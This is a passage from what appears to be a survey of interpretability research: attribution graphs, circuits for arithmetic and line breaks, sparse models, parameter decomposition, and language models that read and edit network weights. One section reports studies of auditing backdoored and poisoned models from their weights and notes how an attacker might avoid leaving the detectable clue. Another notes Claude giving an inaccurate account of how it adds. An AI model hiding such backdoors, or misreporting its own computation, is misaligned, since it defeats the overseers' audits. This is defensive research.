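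The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms. If an MLP adds 10 to some direction in the residual stream and the active features add 7 and 2, the error term is 1. The researchers also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original model's run. The replacement model then reproduces the original output for that prompt exactly, and each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The researchers can therefore calculate every contribution and draw the largest ones as an attribution graph.

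The error terms guarantee an exact match on the prompt, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. These terms stand for whatever the features failed to capture, and nobody knows what they contain. If much of the answer depends on them, the graph explains little. Researchers therefore check a graph by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the predicted effects follow.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, an attribution graph also can't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They add that the general connections between features are too noisy to read, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt. Someone designing the weights would also need to know what the network does on other inputs.

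Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and the examples they published are successes. The estimate is still useful because studies of single circuits rarely report how many attempts failed.

### Three accounts of arithmetic

Several teams have studied how language models do simple arithmetic, and their explanations look very different.

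*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines four models, mainly Llama3-8B. In a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last position. MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer. This circuit of heads and MLPs keeps 96% of the model's performance by the researchers' measure, on prompts the model had answered correctly. Only about 200 neurons per layer need to keep their normal activations.

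Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the two numbers falls in a certain range. Many such neurons each raise the logit of the right answer slightly, and together they raise it more than that of any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a type of rule, but a match required only that the prompts that activate the neuron most strongly and the prompts that fit the rule overlap by more than 60%. The labels are therefore approximate and wouldn't be enough to reconstruct the neurons.

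Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a more unified explanation in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a position along a line with angles on several circles. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 26 have the same angle. They argued that the models add by combining these angles, much as the transformer trained on modular addition does. Two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were among the four that Nikankin and colleagues studied.

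Lindsey and colleagues used replacement models to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They found that it adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model never has to carry a digit, because the estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school, so its description is poor evidence of how it calculates.

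These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different things. The helix is a way of storing numbers. A neuron that reads its period-10 circle can respond to particular last digits, and a neuron that reads the position along the line can respond to a range. Nikankin and colleagues describe rules of these kinds. The two paths in Claude could be large groups of such rules. If one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both, and a third rule can narrow these to one.

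Researchers still disagree about how the neurons work together. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe them as carrying out one general method, while Nikankin and colleagues describe separate rules with no robust algorithm behind them, and see wave-like number features as only part of a more complex mechanism. Both explanations predict a helix, so finding one doesn't settle the disagreement, just as finding the standard representation didn't settle the dispute about permutations. A better test would be to look at where the models make mistakes. Separate rules should fail on particular groups of numbers that few rules cover, whereas a general method should fail more evenly.

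### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed account of a behaviour in a large commercial model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many documents limit the number of characters per line, so a model continuing such a text has to predict when the line ends. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which doesn't include their lengths in characters.

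In the paper's example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" would fit, bringing the line to 46 characters, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. To decide, the model has to use the current count, the limit and the length of the next word.

The model represents the count as a position along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. Within these dimensions, the counts form a twisting curve, part of which looks like a helix. Ten features are each active for a different range of counts, and these ranges overlap to cover the curve.

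An attention head can compare two such positions by rotating one of them. Suppose that each character moves a point 2° around a circle. A count of 42 is then at 84° and a limit of 50 at 100°. A head that rotates the count by 16° makes the two line up exactly. It does the same for a count of 72 and a limit of 80, so it detects that 8 characters remain whatever the limit is. The match score is

cos(2° · (characters remaining − 8)).

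If the model stored each count as a single number, the head could only multiply the count by the limit. The product would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line.

One head of this kind is not enough, because a head tuned to 11 remaining characters gives the same score for 5 and 17, which are both 6 away. Claude has several of these boundary heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes all the relevant distances. The rotation raises the highest cosine similarity between count and limit vectors from about 0.25 to almost 1.

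In the last step, the model compares the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. It represents them in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. With real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some errors came from reducing the model's activations to three dimensions, and some from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

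The mechanism that produces the count is messier. Several heads in the first layer attend to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spread their attention over the words since. The attention remaining on the line break therefore indicates the number of tokens in the line. The heads convert this into characters at about four per token and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

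The evidence for this account is strong. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on predictions of line breaks but little effect on other predictions, and replacing the activations for one count with those for another changed where the model broke the line. The researchers also disrupted the mechanism by inserting the characters "@@" into the aluminum example, which made the model stop predicting a new line. These characters mark positions in records of code changes, and some of the counting heads attend to them as they would to a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

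Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Claude combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one limit, or how it handles words made of several tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* also reports that the work depended heavily on already having a list of features. The team had first tried to train detectors for quantities they expected to find, but this failed because they didn't know which quantities the model tracked.

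*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) comes close to using such a curve as a design. The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to a language model and trained them to move its activations towards a helix for character counts. The average line-break error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Training the same kind of added weights directly on line-breaking reduced the error to 4.6, although the activations then followed the helix less closely. Knowing the curve therefore helped, but good line-breaking also depends on something the curve doesn't describe.

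### Training models to have simpler weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models whose weights are easier to read. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

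They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the loss below a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value. At the end of the text, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, and the model predicts the matching closing mark. A programmer could write this in two lines of RASP.

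Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed, which suggests that they use a similar method, though other methods might fail in the same way.

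Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day of work each. The circuit for tracking a variable's type was only partly readable. A replication has also raised doubts about whether such circuits reflect the method the whole model uses.

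The readability extends beyond the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have also begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with added layers that translate between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's prediction. They describe these results as preliminary.

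### Splitting trained weights into parts

Parameter decomposition aims to write a network's existing weights as a sum of parts, of which the network uses only a few on any given input (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, 2025).

A small matrix shows why these parts can be more useful than individual weights. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two simpler ones:

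- 2 × the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which responds to the sum of the two inputs
- 1 × the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which responds to their difference

For the input (1, 1), the difference is 0, so removing the second part leaves the output at (4, 4). Removing any one of the four original weights would change the output. The two parts therefore describe what the matrix does on this input better than the four weights do.

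*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applies an improved version, called VPD, to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. VPD splits the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into parts that each read one direction and write one direction. This gives about 10,000 active parts, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many have a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to words about time. Most of the parts that determine attention are spread over several heads, which suggests that a list of heads, like the one for the indirect-object circuit, can divide a mechanism in the wrong places.

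VPD also applies a stricter test than most circuit studies do. Removing any combination of the parts that are unnecessary on a given input should do no harm. During training, an optimiser searches for the most harmful combinations. The final decomposition withstood about 20 steps of this search reasonably well but failed badly at 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but it isn't clear how much robustness is enough.

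The parts also lose some of the model's ability:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training needed to reach the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the necessary parts | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

Small differences between the losses in the second column can reflect a lot of training, because language models make most of their progress early and later improvements in loss are small. With only the parts that VPD counts as necessary, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training. The parts left out may contain much of what the model learned later. A commenter on the forum post for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that VPD would have trouble separating mechanisms that the model uses at every position.

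VPD needs a lot of training of its own. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less. It approximates each weight matrix as the product of two matrices made up mostly of zeros, and each unit between the two has only a few incoming and outgoing connections. In tests that replaced a single matrix, the method used less than 1% of the data that transcoders and a version of VPD needed for the same accuracy, and it usually gave circuits with fewer connections. It worked on models with up to 27 billion weights. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once required further training to adjust the non-zero values, because the errors in individual matrices added up.

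These results are about the size of circuits. Even a small circuit still needs an explanation, because an algorithm can find the two sparse matrices without anyone knowing what the units between them do. The method makes a trained model easier to study, but it can't replace training because it starts from the trained weights.

### Could anyone write the weights from these accounts?

Someone could build working versions of the simplest mechanisms from their descriptions. The description of an induction head specifies what each matrix has to do, and the circuit for quotation marks is small enough that every connection can be listed. Rebuilding the quotation-mark circuit would also require constants for the removed parts, because Gao and colleagues fixed those at their average activations rather than at zero.

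From the larger accounts, a programmer could write a new network for the same task but not reproduce the original. Wang and colleagues' description is enough to write a transformer that finds the name that appears only once, but that transformer would lack the backup heads, MLPs and unexplained attention patterns that GPT-2 relies on. Gurnee and colleagues describe the comparison between count and limit well enough for someone to design heads that perform it, but not how the model determines the limit. For arithmetic, the account of Claude's two paths would let someone design a new adder, but approximate labels for 91% of the neurons would not be enough to reconstruct Llama's. An exact circuit like Sah's would be easier to write and more accurate.

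Each of these mechanisms also depends on the rest of the model. The indirect-object circuit needs embeddings that distinguish names from other words, and the line-break mechanism needs a prediction of the next word. Predicting "aluminum" requires knowledge of chemistry and English, which the account of line-breaking does not explain. Such knowledge makes up most of what a language model learns, and none of these studies describes more than a tiny part of it.

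VPD covers more of a model than the other accounts do. Braun and colleagues split every attention and MLP matrix, which together hold about 28 million of their model's 67 million weights. But the parts are lists of numbers that an optimiser found, and a label such as "responds to words about time" doesn't determine those numbers. The researchers used the parts to rewrite by hand how their model predicts emoticons, which required them to understand one behaviour and leave the rest of the trained weights unchanged. Goodfire, the company where much of this work took place, says language models implement algorithms that people have tried and failed to write by hand for decades. Researchers can now write a few of the small mechanisms inside those models by hand, but they can't yet write a whole language model that way.

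## Reading and editing the weights of trained networks

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to predict its behaviour or control it. Researchers have explained parts of GPT-2 and Claude mostly by running the models and studying their activations. Language models have recently attempted two harder tasks: predicting what a network does from its weights alone, and choosing new values for a few weights to change its behaviour.

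### Naming a game from its weights

The MIT researchers who introduced weight-space programming printed the weights of four small networks trained to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, and asked Astra what each network did. Astra named all four games without tools or a list of possible answers. Goworek and colleagues repeated the test three times per network, and Astra and Opus 5.5 were each right all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models did no better than chance, so they must have used the arrangement of the weights.

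A single success can be misleading. Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model could also do this. When Goworek and colleagues ran that model repeatedly, it named the right game in 50 of 132 runs (38%), compared with 17 of 116 (15%) when given shuffled weights.

These networks are also unusually easy to read. Each one receives the game as a 10 × 10 grid, with a separate copy of the grid for each kind of object, such as the player, rewards and obstacles. The prompt explains this layout, so each weight in the first layer can be matched to a square and a kind of object. The slope of the loss with respect to each of these weights is a multiple of the weight's input. If a kind of object never appears on a square during training, the input for that pair is always 0, and its weights keep their small starting values. The first-layer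 weights therefore show where each kind of object appeared during training.

People can also see this record in a heatmap of the sizes of the first-layer weights, which the blogger Sean Goedecke made with a few lines of code. In Goworek and colleagues' version, Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom, Pong's as a column, and Pac-Man's maze as a set of corridors.

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could read more than the layout by training networks on three other games and asking about each network three times.

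| Game | What Astra worked out | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing" | The nine holes and the name of the game, in all three runs | How the player hits a mole |
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets | The player moves down past moving hazards to a moving target | The ship fires the hazards |
| A player stuck on the middle row shoots up and down | In one run, that "up" and "down" fire shots | Missed shots wrap around the screen |

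Astra was clearly reading the weights. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network had trained for less time and used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. In the successful run on the shooting game, it reasoned that a player who never leaves one row must use "up" and "down" for something other than moving. But it usually missed the rules that don't show up as positions, and someone would need those rules to predict how the network behaves.

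### Accurate arithmetic and familiar answers

A language model may also recognise the signs of a well-known training set-up and guess the rest. Ahmed (2026) tested this in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, using Opus 5.5 and small image-recognition networks of about 125,000 weights. Opus 5.5 had no tools and couldn't run the networks.

Some of its calculations were accurate. It correctly inferred from one network's running averages of its activations that training had stopped after about three steps. By default, each training step keeps 90% of the old average, so 0.9³, or about 73%, of the starting value is left after three steps.

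Opus 5.5's claims about what the networks recognise were much less reliable. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Opus 5.5 identified these two groups in the output weights of a network trained on the collection. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. The model found the groups in their new positions, but it named the classes in the standard order, so it was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted. It also misidentified a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as one trained on CIFAR-10's animals, and interpreted one of the network's outputs as "frog" because of a feature that responds most to trees.

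Ahmed concludes that the model combines local arithmetic with prior knowledge of famous datasets rather than tracing how signals flow through the network. Most of these results come from single runs with one model, and Ahmed did not test editing weights.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the MIT experiments with Opus 5.5 on other networks and found the same habit. Kundu trained networks for four simple control tasks and added unused inputs and outputs so that all four had the same shape. That shape happened to match LunarLander, a well-known task, and Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. After Kundu changed the shape, the model noticed the unused inputs in seven of the next 28 attempts and was right each time. It was wrong in the other 21.

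Opus 5.5 did better when it could apply a known method of analysis. Kundu gave it tools for calculating with weights and the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. In all 15 runs, it identified the main induction head by multiplying the heads' weight matrices together, as Elhage and colleagues had done in 2021, although the prompt didn't suggest this. But it also answered "English" every time it was asked for the training language, which was wrong for the Python and Japanese models.

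Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, thinks such abilities probably emerged only because Astra had trained on earlier experiments by people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. This would explain why the models find induction heads, which many papers describe, more reliably than the rules of an unfamiliar game.

### Looking for poisoned models

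If a language model could find hidden behaviour in weights, people could check a suspicious model without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this with pairs of language models that had 190 million weights each. Both models in a pair behaved normally, except that one had learned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra, the language model inspecting them, could read the weights as text but couldn't run any code. The researchers also tested pairs of adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an existing model.

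| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a hidden trigger, at two reasoning settings | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 |

Someone guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 about one time in six, so only the first and third results are good evidence of an ability. Astra never found a trigger or correctly described what a poisoned model or malicious adapter would do.

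Even Astra's perfect score depended on a side effect of the attack. Astra found a few rare tokens whose embeddings were trained in the poisoned model but not in the clean one, and it took these tokens to be the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think the tokens came from the gibberish, which used random tokens from the whole vocabulary. An attacker who used ordinary words for the gibberish might not have left this clue.

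Kundu's audit was more successful than the MIT study, where Astra failed all four attempts, but Kundu told the auditing model, Opus 5.5, which behaviour to look for. The audit used three pairs of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. In each pair, one model had learned to give correct answers and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. In all six runs, Opus 5.5 identified the model that repeated the user's answer, using only the weights and some calculations on them. It looked for attention heads that copy answer labels such as "A" and "B".

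The heads Opus 5.5 named failed Kundu's test, which checks whether a head attends much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. When Opus 5.5 could also see attention patterns, it named heads that passed, again in all six runs. Three pairs is a small sample, and the honest models were poor at multiple-choice questions, so the models in each pair differed mostly in whether they copied the user.

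### Editing a stored fact

People deliberately edited the weights of other networks before they edited those of language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and colleagues, introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), a method for changing one fact in a language model.

ROME treats an MLP as a store of keys and values. When a model reads "Eiffel Tower", the activations of an MLP's hidden neurons at the end of the name form a vector *k*, the key. The MLP's second weight matrix, *W*, turns the key into the value, *Wk*. The MLP adds the value to the residual stream, where later layers can use it to predict "Paris".

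To make the model place the tower in Rome, ROME needs a matrix that turns the tower's key, k\*, into a new value, v\*. It should also change the values for other keys as little as possible. The solution is

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The matrix *C* is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, so it measures how strongly other keys point in each direction. The change to *W* is rank-one, meaning it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Multiplying *W_new* by k\* gives exactly v\*.

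Suppose that keys have two entries and a value is a single number, negative for Paris and positive for Rome. Let W = (−1, 0) and k\* = (1, 1), so the tower's value is −1, and let the wanted value v\* be 1. Suppose also that other keys mostly use the first entry, so *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 1.25, so the row in the formula is (0.2, 0.8). The value has to rise by 2, so the edit adds (0.4, 1.6) to W, which gives W_new = (−0.6, 1.6).

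| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after ROME | Value if the edit ignores C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Louvre | (1, 0) | −1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| A rarely mentioned place | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.6 | 1 |

With *C* in the formula, the edited model still places the Louvre in Paris, but it now places the rarely mentioned place in Rome. This happens because the formula limits changes along the directions that many keys use and allows larger changes along the others.

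ROME still needs some gradient descent. The formula gives the new weights, but Meng and colleagues found v\* by adjusting that one vector until the model gave the new answer, without needing to know what its entries mean.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activations in one place at a time and measured how much of the right answer came back. Restoring the middle-layer MLP activations at the last token of the name had a strong effect. ROME edits at that location worked, which seemed to confirm that the model stored the fact there.

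Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this follows. For each fact, they compared causal tracing results at a layer with how well an edit worked there, and found almost no relationship. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had shown little effect. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. For one kind, tracing results helped predict success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

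An edit to one layer can override a fact stored in another because all layers add to the same residual stream. If a middle layer adds 3 in the direction of "Paris", an edit to another layer can outweigh it by adding 10 in the direction of "Rome", without changing the weights that store the original fact. An edit can therefore succeed even if the editor hasn't found where that fact is stored.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact also changed the facts that depend on it. If an edit gives someone a new brother, for example, the model's answer about that person's siblings should change too. Editing methods often failed to make these related changes, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and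 Anumanchipalli made many edits to the same model one after another. At first the model gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, and later its performance collapsed.

### The edit that stopped Qwen from looping

The best-known edit of 2026 stopped a model from repeating itself, rather than changing a fact. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on maths problems it often repeats itself until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, reports that this happened in 85 of the first 96 answers the MIT researchers tested.

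Astra had a Python environment with the model's weights and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. It traced the looping to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 add to the residual stream. Each hidden neuron in these MLPs has a column of 1,024 output weights. Astra subtracted the looping direction from 64 columns in each layer, which changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. In a two-dimensional example, subtracting 4 times the direction (0, 1) from the column (3, 4) leaves (3, 0), so the neuron no longer adds anything in that direction.

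| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The table suggests that the model could already solve many of the MATH-500 problems, and that the edit let it finish its answers. Before the edit, only about 7% of its answers ended before the limit, and about 8% were right. Afterwards, about 67% ended before the limit and 48% were right.

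A control experiment with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, supports this explanation. Astra's edits raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), the model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local problem that an edit could remove.

It is difficult to tell in advance whether a model has a skill that something is blocking or lacks the skill altogether. When Marasini and colleagues tested agents on this, the three Claude models scored about as well as random guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse. The agents also did far worse than gradient descent at repairing language models.

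The successful Qwen edit also depended on a lot of testing. It used 50 batches of practice problems. The MATH-500 score rose to only 12.3% with 10 batches and 14.1% with 25. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian magazine Инк.

Goworek and colleagues summarise several criticisms of the MIT post. Matthew Honnibal objects to its claim that Astra reads weights "natively", since every experiment with a language model used Python, and the Qwen edit also involved running the model. Curtis Pyke points out that the gain in maths shrinks sharply under other text-generation settings. Andreas Maier regards the networks written from scratch as compiled programs.

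### Another edit with the same effect

Kundu's replication is the best evidence on how to interpret the Qwen edit. Opus 5.5 did the same task with similar practice problems, and its tool also reported average activations for answers that looped and answers that finished. The MATH-500 score rose from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 batches, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50. But Opus 5.5 changed the model's output instead of editing layers 15 and 19.

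One of its changes rescaled the final normalisation step, which multiplied all the logits by the same factor. This has the same effect as changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. The software divides each logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. If the temperature is 0.6, multiplying all the logits by 0.6 cancels the division and raises the effective temperature to 1. Opus 5.5 also adjusted the logits of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning.

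This model's score depends heavily on temperature. In Kundu's tests, the unedited model scored 7.8% at a temperature of 0.6 and 19.6% at 1.0, with one answer per problem. Rescaling the normalisation step alone gave scores of 20.9% to 22.1%. This accounted for about a third of the total gain in maths and nearly all of the gain in following instructions. Users could get this part of the improvement by changing the temperature instead of editing the weights.

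Edits in two different places therefore fixed the same fault. Astra's edit is good evidence that the direction in layers 15 and 19 helps to keep the loops going. It doesn't show why the model starts to loop, or that those layers are the only place to intervene. As with the edits that Hase and colleagues studied, we can learn little from the edit's success about where the original behaviour came from. A stronger test would have the editor predict, before running the edited model, which answers would still loop.

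### Repairs that replace the network

Astra also repaired a network that controlled a simulated car. The car drove into a ramp and stalled. In a single reply, Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. The edit added a separate path through a few neurons in each layer. This path gets the car over the ramp and then switches off so the trained network can drive.

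Kundu tried a similar problem, in which a car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. The trained network always pushed right and never reached the top. Opus 5.5 correctly explained that pushing right can't work on its own because the engine is weaker than gravity on the slope. It then turned one hidden neuron into tanh(1000·v), where *v* is the car's velocity. Since tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, the neuron gives almost exactly 1 for *v* = 0.01 and almost exactly −1 for *v* = −0.01. The rest of the edit makes the car push in the direction it is already moving. Each of the five attempts succeeded in at least 99.9% of test runs.

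On LunarLander, the trained network hovered and never landed. The best of five edits made it land between the flags in 85.6% of runs. For that edit, Opus 5.5 rebuilt a well-known hand-written controller from memory inside the network. In nine of the ten edits across the two tasks, Opus 5.5 disconnected the trained neurons and ran a known controller in their place.

So the diagnosis was right, but most of the repairs hardly depended on it. When Opus 5.5 wrote LunarLander networks starting from all zeros, the best one averaged 260.6, against 249.5 for the best repaired network. Astra's car is a better example of editing, because the trained network still does part of the driving. Even there, Astra only had to know when the network fails and what to do instead, not how the rest of it works.

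### Fixing loops with a fixed procedure

If a simple procedure can find edits as good as those a language model proposes, a successful edit is weak evidence of understanding. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) describes such a procedure. It checks the weights and activations for signs of a fault, calculates a candidate edit with a formula, and tests the edit on separate examples. If the edit doesn't help enough, or damages other abilities too much, the procedure undoes it.

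For models that reason for too long, Yao edits the output weights of the marker that ends the reasoning. The procedure uses eight practice answers to compare the model's activations in repetitive passages with those in normal reasoning. Suppose the normal activations are (1, 0) and the repetitive ones are (1, 1). The part of (1, 1) perpendicular to (1, 0) is (0, 1). Adding 3 × (0, 1) to the marker's output weights raises its logit by 3 in repetitive passages and leaves it unchanged in normal ones. Yao's full formula also accounts for how much the activations vary.

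Yao calculated one such edit from maths problems and applied it to an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. The model then solved 84.2% of a set of programming problems with a budget of about 1,000 tokens each, 14.6 percentage points more than with a standard method that forces the model to stop reasoning in time to write an answer. Yao repeated the calculation with five sets of practice answers, but only three of the edits passed the procedure's checks, and those three averaged 75.4%.

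In another test, the procedure had to choose the right kind of repair for a faulty network. It was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a language model with 27 billion weights and the same tools. That model is much weaker than Astra, so the result doesn't show that the procedure would beat a frontier model.

The procedure also relies on human knowledge. Yao designed it after other researchers had described the looping problem, and it checks for a few known types of fault. It can repair a network without anyone understanding that particular network, but someone had to know which measurements would reveal a fault.

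Yao also proves that when the earlier weights stay fixed, editing a single linear layer can only change the weighted sums of the features it already receives. This fits with what happened to Gemma 3 270M, although Astra was free to edit several of its layers.

### Writing examples into weights

A fixed procedure was less successful in a study of how models learn from examples in a prompt. If a prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, a language model can usually translate the next word. Earlier researchers had found that such examples shift the model's activations in almost the same direction whichever word it is translating. They called this shift a task vector, and adding it to the activations reproduces much of the examples' effect.

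In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked frontier models to edit the weights of a small Qwen model so that it could do six tasks with no examples in the prompt. The tasks included finding opposites, naming capitals and doubling numbers. Each editor got 16 examples and could run the model 50 times.

| Method | Average accuracy |
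|---|---|
| Unedited model, no examples | 0.3% |
| Unedited model, 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% |
| Edits by Claude Fable 5.1, finished runs | 88.5% |
| Edits by GPT-6 Astra, finished runs | 92.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the 16 examples, four methods | 86.5% to 88.2% |
| Task vector written by a script, three versions | 55.7% to 59.2% |

In 89 of 138 runs, the editor's main strategy was to measure the task vector and write it into the weights, although its prompt didn't mention task vectors. Many of the edits treated an MLP as a key-value memory, as ROME does. The editor took an almost inactive hidden neuron, set its input weights to detect the format of the input prompt (the key), and set its output weights to add the task vector (the value).

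The script used the same construction without a language model. It did about as well as the editors on opposites and capitals, but much worse on translation, and it almost always failed at arithmetic. The editors succeeded there because they could adapt the method. This is the clearest case of a language model doing better than a simple automatic version of the same idea.

The editors also used their own knowledge of the tasks to write extra examples, which in some runs covered almost all of the hidden test questions. When the editors could use only the 16 examples, Astra's average fell to 81.0%, below the results of fine-tuning. Skianis and Likas also gave an editor the test questions, without answers, and a description of the task. For the two arithmetic tasks, it wrote circuits that were 100% accurate on new numbers, but the edits badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text,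 raising its perplexity to 752,686 in one case.

The editors had found a signal that the model already responds to, so they didn't need to know how later layers turn it into a French word. Their edits worked only under narrow conditions. When Skianis and Likas phrased the same tasks as questions and answers, the accuracy of the model with Fable's edits fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt still got 89%. They then showed an editor four different wordings and told it that its score would depend on all of them. Average accuracy across the wordings rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the typical edit grew to about 8.7 million weights.

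## Mathematical limits on recovering a mechanism from a network

People and language models can edit a network without knowing most of its mechanism. Some obstacles to recovering the whole mechanism are mathematical, so better tools wouldn't remove them. How much these obstacles matter in practice depends on how closely trained networks resemble the networks in the proofs.

### Several explanations of one network

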